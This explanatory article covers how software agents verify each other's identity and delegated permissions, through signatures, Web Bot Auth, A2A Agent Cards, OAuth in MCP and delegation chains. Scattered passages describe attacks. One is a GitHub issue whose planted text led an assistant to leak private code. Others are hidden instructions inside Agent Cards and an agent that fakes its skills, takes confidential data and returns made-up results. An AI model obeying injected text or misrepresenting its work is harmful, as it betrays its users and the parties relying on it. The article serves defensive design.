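# How software agents verify each other's identity and permissions, and what makes the practice spread

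## What does it mean for one software agent to verify another?

Agent verification means that one software agent checks, before dealing with another, whom the other agent works for and what it may do on that party's behalf. An agent here is software that pursues a task over several steps and acts on outside systems without a person approving each step. Many agents run on language models, and companies already use them across organisational boundaries, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports. An agent working outside its own company's systems encounters agents that strangers run.

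Suppose a company that makes water pumps uses an agent to buy its parts. The agent receives a message from another agent that claims to sell for a bearing manufacturer, one of the company's longtime suppliers. The message offers 4,000 bearings at 8 per cent below the usual price if the pump maker orders today and pays into a new bank account. The offer could be genuine, since suppliers do clear stock and change banks. It could also come from an impostor, a party that falsely claims an identity or an authority, in which case the pump maker would pay for bearings that never arrive.

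The purchasing agent has several questions to settle, and an answer to one does not answer the others:

- Which software sent the message?
- Who is its principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and who answers for it?
- What may it do for that principal? Quoting a price is one thing, changing the bank account another.
- Is that authority still in force today?
- Will it behave well, for instance by keeping to the price it quoted?

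"Which software" can mean several things. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, separates a program from one running instance of it, a distinction that came up at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Suppose the bearing manufacturer rents its sales agent from a software firm, and the firm rents the same program to 300 other sellers. If the pump maker knows only which program sent the message, it knows almost nothing about which seller is behind it. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish further between the trained model, the agent someone has configured from it, the process now running on some machine, and the authority a principal has passed on.

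Authentication means establishing who the other party is, and in a purchase the principal matters most. An agent has no legal personhood, so if the bearings never arrive, the pump maker needs a company to claim against. Flanagan thinks determining liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent.

Authorization means establishing what the other party may do. The bearing manufacturer might let its agent quote prices and accept orders up to $50,000, and nothing else. This is delegation, in which a principal passes limited authority to an agent. An agent can also delegate to another agent, as when the sales agent lets a second agent handle delivery dates but not prices. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes binding an identity, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which sets bounds on the authority. Flanagan points out that a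 service can even confirm an agent's authority without learning which person granted it.

Authority can also end before a credential expires. If the manufacturer dropped its software firm last week, for example, it needs to cancel the credential early, which is called revocation. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks the status of an authority each time someone relies on it. Under this protocol, the pump maker would check when the offer arrives and again just before the money moves.

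Good behaviour is separate from all of these. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) puts bounded claims about an agent's reliability in a separate profile, because an identity credential covers only who is acting and with what authority.

### Credentials, signatures and certificates

A credential is a statement about an agent that its recipient can check, usually through a digital signature. The issuer creates and signs the credential, the holder keeps and presents it, and the verifier checks it and decides whether to proceed. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It explains these roles with a university that issues a degree, a graduate who holds it, and an employer whose system checks it. In the purchase, the bearing manufacturer is the issuer, and its credential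 might state that the sales agent may accept orders up to $50,000 until the end of March. The sales agent is the holder, and the purchasing agent is the verifier.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with the text of the credential to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the text. If someone changes $50,000 in the text to $500,000, the test fails. A signature that passes shows that the text is unaltered and came from whoever controls the private key.

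A signature does not show that a message is fresh. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that signatures do not protect against replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again. The usual remedy is a challenge, in which the purchasing agent sends a number it has never used before and the sales agent signs it with the private key that matches the public key in its credential. An impostor with only a recording of an earlier exchange cannot sign the new number.

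All of this works only if the pump maker knows which public key belongs to the bearing manufacturer. An organisation called a certificate authority can supply this information by signing a certificate, a document stating that a given public key belongs to a given name. The purchasing agent then needs only the authority's own public key in advance, and one authority can vouch for many thousands of suppliers. The pump maker still has to trust the authority to have checked carefully who asked for the certificate.

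According to *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a draft of the central W3C standard, a verifier checks that the credential has the right form, that the proof (here the signature) is valid, and that the status check succeeds if there is one. For the status check, issuers can publish lists of the credentials they have suspended or revoked.

### Why the older methods fit badly

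Passwords, codes sent to a phone and identity documents all rely on the user being a person with a memory, a phone and a face. NIST's guidelines explicitly define their subject as a natural person. A passport ties a name to a body, but an agent has no body, and its operator can run thousands of copies of one configuration at once.

Companies and individuals often get round this by giving the agent a person's login. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo call this a common pattern and object that it destroys accountability, since the service may be unable to tell the agent from the human. If the sales agent logs in to the pump maker's ordering portal as the manufacturer's sales manager, the portal's records will name the manager. The agent also gets all her permissions, however narrow its task, a fault that Kalyanasundaram (2026), in *Identity and Access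 Management for AI Agents*, finds in every arrangement of this type. Sending a code to her phone does not fix this. Either she reads out a code for each order, which defeats most of the purpose of having an agent, or she gets into the habit of approving whatever appears. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this habit to the one attackers exploit when they flood a user with login prompts until the user accepts one.

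Companies have long connected fixed software in other ways, typically with a single secret key that a service gives to a customer's program and that the program sends with every request. This is tolerable when two firms have a contract and one program runs for years, but it has well-known faults. The key does not prove identity, because it works for anyone who has a copy, and it often gives far more access than the task requires. Programmers also leave such keys in configuration files and logs. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes keys held in hardware instead, describes what agents mostly get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets" (a bearer secret works for whoever presents it).

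Agents make each of these faults worse. There are many of them. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of large companies' systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one, though that count includes ordinary programs as well as agents. Many agents exist only for one task, so a key that stays valid for a year can still be used long after its agent is gone. Each pair of parties also needs its own shared key. If each of 200 buyers deals with each of 300 suppliers, they need 60,000 shared keys, but only 500 key pairs if each party signs for itself.

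Verification is hardest between strangers, because two parties can agree on a shared key only after they have identified each other some other way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's plan for a demonstration project on agent identity. At first, the project will cover only agents inside an enterprise, where the owner has more control. It will leave out external agents from untrusted sources, as in the bearing offer. Even for the easier setting, the paper seeks public comment on basic questions, including how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how its owner should issue and revoke its keys.

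Specialists disagree about how poorly identity systems built for humans suit agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending those systems cannot work and that engineers must design agent identity from first principles. Kalyanasundaram, who works for the software company WSO2, wants to extend the standards that companies already use, and Fisher and Galluzzo take a similar position. For a purchase like this one, extending existing standards looks closer to right. Signatures work as well for a program as for a person, and the pump maker and its supplier mainly lack an agreement on who should issue credentials and what the credentials should state. Otsuka and colleagues have a stronger case about conduct. The same model can give different outputs on the same inputs, so a credential that correctly identifies an agent cannot guarantee what the agent will do.

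### What a valid credential leaves open

A correctly signed statement can be false, as Sporny and colleagues point out. They distinguish verification, which means checking whether a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer, from validation, in which the verifier applies its own rules before relying on the contents. Suppose an impostor registers a company whose name differs from the bearing manufacturer's by one letter and obtains a genuine certificate for that name, or a clerk at the real manufacturer types one zero too many into the order limit. The signatures are valid in both cases, but the pump maker can still lose money. To protect itself, it needs rules about which issuers to trust for which claims. A university, for example, is a good authority on who holds its degrees but not on who can pay a bill.

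Someone may also have copied the sales agent's private key. The thief can then answer any challenge correctly, and revocation helps only after the manufacturer has noticed the theft and the purchasing agent has looked up the status.

The agent using a credential may also differ from the agent that received it. Decentralised identifiers let a party prove its identity without depending on one platform's identity service, but they do not ensure that nobody has modified the agent since the issuer signed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that they also do not by themselves verify legal authority to act. According to Otsuka and colleagues, credentials for running processes can show that the other party is a trusted process, but not what that process will do next.

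An attacker doesn't need to modify or impersonate an agent, either, if the agent will follow instructions in the text it reads. In May 2025, security researchers showed this on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, by placing malicious text in a public issue, or bug report. An AI assistant with access to a user's private code read the text, followed its instructions, and leaked private data. It was the assistant the user had connected, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. Kalyanasundaram, who recounts the case, blames the lack of limits on the agent's permissions and argues that narrower permissions would have weakened the attack even with the malicious text in place. That seems right, but narrower permissions wouldn't have made the agent any harder to manipulate. Enterprise Security Tech reported on security guidance that warns of a similar risk in business, where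 a compromised agent approves payments or alters contracts while the audit logs look legitimate.

So a valid credential from the sales agent would show the pump maker which company to hold to the deal and what the agent may agree to, but not whether the bearings are any good.

### Issued, presented, checked, acted on

A credential protects the pump maker only if four separate things happen.

| Event | Who does it | In the purchase |
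|---|---|---|
| Issued | Issuer | The bearing manufacturer signs a credential for its sales agent |
| Presented | Holder | The sales agent sends the credential with its offer |
| Checked | Verifier | The purchasing agent tests the signature, the dates and the revocation status |
| Failure acted on | Verifier | The purchasing agent refuses the order if a test fails |

Any of these steps can happen without the next. The manufacturer may pay for a credential that its agent never sends. The agent may send it to a buyer whose software ignores it. The buyer's software may check the signature, find it invalid, log the failure and place the order anyway. Adoption figures usually count one of these steps, often issuing, because an issuer can easily count the credentials it has signed. But many credentials can be issued without protecting anyone, because an impostor is stopped only when a verifier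 rejects it.

The purchasing agent also needs a rule for parties that present no credential. Under optional checking, it checks a credential if the other side presents one, but also deals with parties that present none. Under required checking, it deals only with parties that present a valid credential. The impostor with the new bank account doesn't need to forge a credential under optional checking, because it can send the offer without one.

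## How can an agent prove who it is?

Before the pump maker can refuse unsigned offers, its suppliers' agents need signing keys, and its own agent needs a way to find the matching public keys. Engineers have proposed several designs, which differ in who issues the identity, what the agent signs, where the verifier gets the key, and what a successful check leaves unproved.

### Web Bot Auth

Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by their network address and their User-Agent, a line of text in which a program names itself. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* why neither works well. Anyone can copy a User-Agent line, and an address on a cloud platform belongs to the platform, so it is weak evidence about the customer renting the machine. Their draft standard, Web Bot Auth, has the agent sign every request instead. It builds on HTTP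 Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a finished standard for signing parts of a web request.

Suppose the bearing manufacturer's sales agent opens a page on the pump maker's ordering portal. The manufacturer has already published the agent's public keys in a file, the key directory, at a fixed path on its own web domain. One request then goes as follows:

1. The agent writes its request and adds three headers, which are lines of data that travel with a web request. One gives the address of the key directory, one lists what the signature covers, and one holds the signature.
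2. The signature covers at least the portal's host name and the directory's address. It also covers the time of signing, an expiry time, a short fingerprint of the key, and a tag that marks it as a Web Bot Auth signature.
3. The portal fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, picks the key with that fingerprint and tests the signature.
4. The portal keeps a copy of the directory, so later requests need no fetch.

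The manufacturer vouches for its own keys by publishing them in a directory on a domain it controls, and no outside body issues the identity. The portal identifies the agent by the directory's address, so it still recognizes the agent if the manufacturer changes keys but keeps the same address. The portal must record which directory each key came from. If it looked up keys by fingerprint alone, an impostor could sign with its own key and name the manufacturer's directory, and the portal would attribute the request to the manufacturer.

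The expiry time limits replay, in which someone captures a signed request and sends it again. Meunier and Major's sample request expires 11,111 seconds (about three hours) after signing, and they recommend 24 hours at most. Until the request expires, whoever captures it can also change any part the signature doesn't cover. A signature that covers only the host name and the directory address stays valid for any page and any content on that host. The agent can narrow this by signing the path as well. To protect the content of an order, it must also sign a digest, a short value computed from the content. The draft leaves the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no content to protect.

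Single-use numbers, the usual remedy for replay, are also optional. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a stricter use of the same signatures. Each signature lasts at most five minutes, and the site records its single-use number so that a second copy fails. The whole exchange, which also checks payment and terms of access, added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request on one processor. A three-hour window probably does little harm for reading pages, but the pump maker would do well to insist on the digest and the single-use number for an order of 4,000 bearings.

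Patton (2025), of the network company Cloudflare, told the IETF's HTTP group that he and a colleague feared the mechanism might be too weak. He proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a captured signature would fail on any other connection. Meunier and Major don't tie signatures to the connection, so that a signed request can pass through intermediary servers and still verify. The two aims conflict because each intermediary opens a new connection.

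The draft has no mechanism for revoking keys. If a thief copies the agent's private key, the manufacturer can only remove the matching public key from its directory. Each site keeps accepting that key until the site's stored copy expires, which takes up to a day in the sample directory.

A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key from that directory signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again at a new one. The signer may not even be the party the portal needs to identify. Lee's *The age of agents* describes agents whose browsing platform signs for whichever customer is using it. If the sales agent worked through such a platform, the signature would identify the platform but not the company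 the agent was working for.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF's working group adopted it on 1 September 2026, and Meunier and Major intend it to become a standard. The group is behind schedule, since the milestones on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page called for it to submit a finished specification for approval in April. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish more about themselves and their agents. Chowdhury notes that this includes an agent's purpose and expected request rate.

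The charter also limits the working group to websites that mainly serve people, and excludes interfaces between agents. It therefore covers the sales agent's visit to the portal but not its message to the purchasing agent. Two agents could still use the signatures, which would work on any web request, but they would have no standard for doing so.

### Signed Agent Cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers communication between agents, which Web Bot Auth leaves out. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and transferred it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. An agent that accepts work publishes an Agent Card, a structured file at a fixed path on its domain. Other agents read the card to decide whether to work with that agent.

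*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in the current version of the card. The eight required fields give the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where it takes messages, the protocol features it supports, its input and output formats, and its skills. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the signature and the organisation behind the agent are both optional fields. A card can therefore satisfy the protocol without naming the company that the pump maker would hold to the deal. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares an unsigned card to a business card, on which anyone can claim to be a doctor.

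*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how card signing works. Two programs may write the same card with different field order or spacing, and a signature made on one version would fail on the other. So the signer first puts the card into a canonical form, with fixed field order and no extra spaces. It then signs the result and attaches a header that contains the algorithm's name, an identifier for the key and, optionally, an address from which to fetch the key. The verifier puts the received card into the same form, gets the key and checks the signature.

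The weak point is the key's address, because the signer chooses it. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where the agent receives messages. The attacker can sign the copy with a new key and point the header to their own key file. The signature is then valid, but it shows only that nobody has altered the card since the attacker signed it.

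A2A's designers leave it to each verifier to decide whose keys to accept. In the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, the programmer supplies the function that turns a key identifier and an address into a key. The pump maker could write that function in several ways:

- It could accept only keys from the domain in the supplier's file. This is simple, but if the card comes straight from that domain over an encrypted connection, the signature adds little.
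- It could keep its own list of approved keys, which works for suppliers it already knows.
- It could rely on a catalogue that vets its entries. The signature then earns its keep, because the card has passed through other hands, but Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry.

Cards also describe only the agent that receives work. The agent that starts the conversation identifies itself in one of the ways the card specifies, such as a shared key or a certificate. In the bearing offer, the unknown agent wrote first, so the purchasing agent's safest move would be to ignore any address in the message, fetch the card from the domain it has on file for the manufacturer, and ask the agent listed there whether the offer is real.

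Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a card correctly signed by the right company may still exaggerate the agent's skills or carry hidden instructions for the language model that reads it. They tested nine language models as judges of such cards, and the models caught between 25.8 and 92.3 per cent of synthetic attacks. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed the protocol's rules and found eleven weaknesses that remain even if every party follows every rule and signs its cards. In one, an agent advertises skills it lacks, receives confidential data along with the task, and returns made-up results. The protocol registers no error, because the agent's skills are self-reported.

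### Agent Name Service

Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open specification, hosted by a Linux Foundation entity, that gives each agent a name based on a web domain. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* shows a sample name made up of a version number followed by payments.example.com. A registration authority records the agent, a certificate ties a public key to the name, and the registration goes into a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can change or delete an entry without being noticed.

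The purchasing agent would check that the sales agent's identity belongs to the manufacturer's domain, that the registration is current, and that the agent it is talking to holds the private key. Checking the registration is an advantage over Web Bot Auth, where a site detects a withdrawn key only when it refreshes its copy of the directory. The project also provides software that checks a registration's receipt (its proof of entry in the log) without contacting the log.

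The log helps the manufacturer more than the pump maker. If someone tricks the registration authority into listing a false agent under the manufacturer's domain, the manufacturer can find the entry by checking the log. The log doesn't help against an impostor that owns a domain one letter away from the manufacturer's, because the impostor's registration is accurate. ERC-8004, a proposed registry of agents on the Ethereum blockchain, also makes registrations public.

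The ANS specifications are still drafts. According to the project, they establish only an agent's identity and leave each application to decide what that agent may do.

### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder can create without applying to a central registry. The W3C standard allows many kinds, and the verifier uses a prefix in the identifier to work out where to find the holder's public keys. If the prefix is did:web, the verifier fetches a file from a web domain, much as in Web Bot Auth. If it is did:key, the identifier contains the public key itself, so there is nothing to fetch. Other kinds keep the keys on a blockchain.

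On its own, such an identifier shows only that the same key holder has come back. A verifiable credential adds a statement about that holder, signed by someone else. In the purchase, the manufacturer's credential would contain the sales agent's identifier. The purchasing agent would look up the manufacturer's key to check the credential and the sales agent's key to check the reply to its challenge.

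The purchasing agent now needs to know that the first key really is the manufacturer's. A bank or a company register could sign another credential confirming this, but the pump maker would have to trust the signer. Strangers may have no issuer that they both trust. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a shared trust anchor among the reasons agents from different organisations cannot verify each other.

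Zou and colleagues propose going beyond naming one principal, with an identity card that carries separate signed statements about who developed the agent, which code package it runs, who operates it and in what setting. An attacker who took over the operator's systems could not then pass the agent off as another developer's work. Whoever distributes a skill would also sign a credential for it, whereas A2A relies on the agent's own claims about its skills. The proposal is still only a design, and they have left security proofs, performance tests and deployment reports to later work. They had built an earlier system on a blockchain but moved away from it because of transaction delays, fees and the need for every participant to share one ledger.

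Others are fitting the same tools to existing protocols. The Agent Network Protocol, another protocol for agent communication, uses decentralised identifiers to help agents find each other. An individual draft submitted to the IETF would turn A2A's Agent Cards into credentials whose holder can choose which fields to reveal.

### Workload identity inside an organisation

Large companies already have to verify the identity of their own programs. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each running program, called a workload, an identity. The company runs a server that issues identities, and a helper on each machine inspects any program that asks for one, for instance by looking at the account that started it. If the program matches a rule the company has set, it gets a short-lived certificate that names it within the company's trust domain. When two workloads connect, each presents its certificate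 and checks the other's against the company's root keys.

Programmers no longer need to leave long-lived secret keys in configuration files, which removes one of the main faults of the older methods. This design is also the only one here in which someone routinely inspects the running program before issuing the identity, whereas Web Bot Auth accepts any program that holds the key.

A verifier outside the company can't check the certificate without the company's root keys. Two companies can exchange root keys, but then they have already dealt with each other. The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is developing standards for workloads that communicate across systems. Zou and colleagues write that the certificate identifies only the running instance, not its developer, code or operator. It can still form one layer of a larger system. For example, Microsoft's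 AgentMesh, which they describe, adds SPIFFE identities and a policy engine on top of existing communication protocols.

### What two strangers must already trust

| Design | Can agents with no prior relationship use it? | What both must already trust |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, to recognise a web address | The domain name system and the certificate authorities behind encrypted web connections |
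| Signed Agent Card | Only if the verifier has a rule for whose key to accept | A domain, a catalogue or a list of keys |
| Agent Name Service | Yes, to recognise a domain | Domain names, certificate authorities, the registration authority and the log |
| Decentralised identifier with credential | Yes for the identifier; the credential helps only if the verifier accepts its issuer | The issuer, and whatever system holds the keys |
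| Workload identity | No, unless their organisations have exchanged root keys | Each other's issuing servers |

An agent proves who it is to a stranger mainly through a domain name. Web Bot Auth and ANS depend on domain names, as do the simplest forms of Agent Cards and decentralised identifiers. This is sensible, because nearly every company has a domain and certificate authorities already vouch for domains. Meunier and Major required their design to work without earlier contact between the two sides.

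Checking a signature against a domain shows that the signer controls the domain, but not which company the signer is. The pump maker has bought from the manufacturer for years, so its agent can compare the domain on old invoices with the one behind the signature. The impostor with the new bank account fails this check because it cannot publish keys at the manufacturer's domain. With a first-time supplier, the pump maker would need a third party it already trusts to confirm which company controls the domain, and none of the designs supplies one. Credentials come closest because they give a bank or a register a standard way to state that fact. I expect working systems to use a domain to find the key and a credential to connect the domain to a company.

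### Who controls the machine

All these designs rely on a private key, and whoever runs the machine can use that key as they like. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) calls this party the host and objects that A2A and similar schemes assume the host is honest. A dishonest host can swap the model, edit the output or write its own message, and the signature will still be valid. The paper cites reports of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

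One proposed method is to give the agent a document that states its configuration and to attach to each output a proof that it came from that configuration. For an agent that calls a commercial language model over the internet, the proof can be a notarised transcript of the call. In tests, calls with such proofs typically took less than three times as long as direct calls. The method still requires trust in the company that runs the model, and a host can still withhold outputs it dislikes.

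How much this matters depends on what the verifier wants to know. The pump maker wants a company to be responsible for the order, and the manufacturer is bound by the offer even if its staff typed it themselves. The objection is more serious where people rely on the agent because nobody is supposed to be steering it, as with an automated arbitrator or a fund that advertises trading by AI.

### Replacing a signature algorithm

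A large enough quantum computer could forge signatures made with RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of signature algorithm, by working out the private key from the public key. Agents use both families. Meunier and Major give examples of each for Web Bot Auth, and Ghumare signs a sample Agent Card with an elliptic-curve key. This risk is a good reason to prefer designs that let operators replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it.

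Most of these designs allow for a change of algorithm. Web Bot Auth takes its algorithms from a public register that engineers can add to, and because the portal identifies the agent by an address, a new type of key does not change who the agent is. A2A's signature header specifies the algorithm used. Both also allow several signatures at once, so an agent could sign with the old and new algorithms during a changeover. The change is harder with did:key identifiers because the key itself serves as the agent's name. Changing the key therefore changes the name, and issuers must replace every credential that contains the old one.

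Adding a new algorithm protects nobody while verifiers still accept the broken one, because an attacker can still use it to forge signatures. AG2 has each verifier keep a list of allowed algorithms and advises keeping it short. Someone at the pump maker would have to remove the broken algorithm from the list, and its agent would then reject every honest supplier that had not yet switched.

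## How can an agent prove what it is allowed to do?

A correctly identified agent can still exceed its instructions. Suppose the sales agent has a $50,000 limit but accepts an order for $80,000, and its credential states only whom it works for. Every signature is valid, and the pump maker cannot see that anything is wrong, because the limit exists only in the agent's instructions or in settings on the manufacturer's side. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, call such limits one-sided, because the service at the other end has no information about them. They imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal gives it a record that includes a video assessment, and it writes a diagnosis without the video. If the login had stated the agent's limits, the portal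 could have requested a human review.

### OAuth access tokens

Ordinary software can already state such limits through OAuth, the standard behind the screen where you choose whether an app may see your calendar. Suppose an engineer at the pump maker plans to visit the bearing factory, and a software travel agent needs to know which days she is free.

1. The agent sends her to the calendar company's authorization server, the system that issues permissions, and asks for read access to her calendar.
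2. She logs in there and approves the request. The agent never sees her password.
3. The server gives the agent an access token, which is a string of characters.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service checks it before answering.

The token contains or points to the information the calendar service needs: the engineer granted it, its scope (what it allows) is reading entries but not changing them, its audience (the service meant to receive it) is only the calendar service, and it expires after, say, an hour. If the agent tries to delete a meeting, the service refuses.

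Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief who copies one from a log can read the calendar until the token expires, and according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the thief's requests look legitimate to the service. A short lifetime limits how long the thief can use the token, and its audience limits which services accept it. Naming a public key in the token gives stronger protection, because the holder must also sign fresh data with the matching private key.

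### How the Model Context Protocol came to use OAuth

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as searching a calendar or booking a room, and an MCP client inside the AI application calls them. The first version was mainly for servers on the user's own computer and required no authentication, which became a problem once companies put servers on the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes up to November 2025, and *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains the latest rules.

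| Revision | Main change |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth becomes the framework for servers reached over the web, with automatic registration of clients recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers publish which authorization server they use; each token names the server it is for, and other servers must reject it |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients preferably identify themselves by a web address, with automatic registration as a fallback |
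| 28 July 2026 | Automatic registration deprecated; clients check which authorization server answered them |

Since the June 2025 change, MCP servers must refuse tokens meant for any other recipient, and they may not pass such tokens on. Suppose the travel agent uses one MCP server to search for hotels and another to read the calendar. If the same token worked at both, a dishonest hotel-search server could use it to read the engineer's calendar. The July 2026 check deals with a client that uses several authorization servers and might send one server's approval code to another. The client records which server it expects a reply from and compares that with the name in the reply. Authorization servers may still omit the name, in which case the client usually proceeds without the check.

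Authorization as a whole remains optional in MCP, and many servers use none.

Registration has been the hardest part to get right. Traditionally, a developer signs up with a service by hand and receives an identifier for the app, so the service has some information about who built it. Manual registration doesn't scale to MCP, where any client may connect to any server. Under automatic registration (formally, dynamic client registration), an unknown client sends a name and a return address, and the server issues an identifier on the spot. The server has no other information about the client, so an impostor can register under the name of a well-known assistant, and the engineer will see that name on the approval screen. A program also gets a new identifier each time it registers, so the server can't build up a history for it.

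Under the preferred method, the client's identifier is a web address that points to a file with the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside matches the address. This ties the client to a domain, as with Web Bot Auth. An impostor can present another client's address, but the server sends the approval code only to a return address listed in the file, so an impostor on another website doesn't receive it. This helps less when the client is a program on a laptop, because the return address is often the laptop itself, where other programs may be able to intercept the code.

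MCP also lets an agent request more permissions during a task. If the travel agent can read the calendar but now needs to add a flight, the server lists the missing scope, and the client requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. The agent keeps the permissions it still needs, but over a long task it also accumulates permissions it needed only once. The engineer may also have to approve each addition, which again encourages approving whatever appears.

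### Passing on part of the authority

The engineer now lets the travel agent spend $500 on her trip. It books flights itself but uses another company's agent for hotels, which it authorizes to spend $200 of that budget. OAuth is poorly suited to this because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, it assumes a single step of delegation, with a person there to consent. They also found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that a verifier can check cryptographically.

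South and colleagues build the first link from three tokens. The service where the engineer logs in signs an ID token that states who she is. A second token describes the agent. The engineer signs the third, a delegation token, which contains references to the other two, the limits on the agent, and conditions such as an expiry time and an address for checking revocation. The paper only sketches how one agent would pass limits to another, but the same kind of signed statement can serve as the second link. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a related proposal, requires that no step grant more than the delegator holds and that systems validate the whole chain. In this case the chain would have three signed statements:

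| Signed by | Statement |
|---|---|
| The engineer | The travel agent, which holds key T, may spend up to $500 on travel until Friday and may pass on part of this |
| The travel agent, with key T | The hotel agent, which holds key H, may spend up to $200 on hotel rooms until Thursday |
| The hotel agent, with key H | Book this room for $180 (plus a single-use number from the hotel) |

The second and third statements each include a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can attach the $200 grant to a different chain. The hotel's booking system is the last verifier, and it works from the top down:

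1. It confirms, through a login provider it trusts, who the engineer is and which key is hers.
2. It tests her signature on the first statement and reads key T from it.
3. It tests the second statement with key T and reads key H from it.
4. It tests the booking with key H and checks that the single-use number is the one it just sent.
5. It compares the limits. $200 is within $500, hotel rooms are travel, Thursday comes before Friday, and $180 is within $200.
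6. It checks that nobody has revoked either grant.

The travel agent, which has a $500 limit, can still sign a statement granting another agent $700, so the verifier has to enforce every limit in the chain. If the limits are L₁ to Lₙ, the last agent can spend at most min(L₁, …, Lₙ), which is $500 here. A strict verifier would reject the chain altogether. A hotel that checked only the last grant would find a valid signature and could wrongly accept a $700 charge.

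The chain doesn't keep a running total, either. After passing on $200, the travel agent should have $300 left, but it still holds a valid statement for $500. It could buy a $500 flight while the hotel agent books the $180 room, for a total of $680, and the airline and the hotel would each have verified a correct chain. Someone who sees all the charges has to add them up, and the obvious candidate is the company that issued the engineer's card.

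With OAuth token exchange, an internet standard since 2020, the hotel agent instead takes the token it received from the travel agent to an authorization server and trades it for a new one that works at the hotel. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes two kinds of result. With impersonation, the new token names only the engineer, and the hotel can't tell that an agent is involved. With delegation, it names the engineer as the person represented and the hotel agent as the current actor, and it can list the travel agent as an earlier one. But under the standard, the hotel may not use earlier actors in deciding on access, so it has to trust the authorization server to have applied the $200 limit.

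This works inside one company, where every system trusts the same server, but it is much weaker between systems that don't share a trusted server. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, write that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors across successive exchanges. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain the verifier sees and whether it can check the chain cryptographically. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, likewise finds no consistent way to represent who acts for whom across token types. Both proposals are drafts.

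### If the engineer cancels midway

Suppose her trip falls through at 10:10, after the travel agent has passed on the $200 but before the hotel agent has booked. In the signed chain, revoking the first statement also invalidates the second, because the travel agent's authority came only from her. She can do this without knowing that the hotel agent exists.

This works only if the hotel checks the status when it takes the booking. If it last checked at 10:00 and reuses the result for an hour, it will accept the booking until 11:00, even if the status has changed since.

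Cancelling is less reliable with token exchange. Jones explains that an exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, so revoking the first cancels the second only if the particular system is built to do that. If the hotel agent obtained a one-hour token at 10:05, it could keep booking until 11:05, nearly an hour after the engineer cancelled. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this exposure. One of Jones's sample tokens lasts a minute, which would cut the exposure to a minute, but the hotel agent would then have to go back to the authorization server constantly. An agent on a long task can hold a refresh token, which it trades for new access tokens, and the server can enforce a cancellation by refusing the next trade. None of these measures undoes a booking the hotel has already accepted, so the engineer would have to cancel it under the hotel's own terms.

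### Signed payment mandates

A booking system can easily check a $180 price against a $200 limit, but it would have more trouble deciding whether airport parking counts as "travel". South and colleagues conclude that instructions in ordinary language are too ambiguous to enforce on their own. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into fixed rules, which the user then reviews and ordinary software enforces. The user can still miss a mistranslation, especially in a long set of rules.

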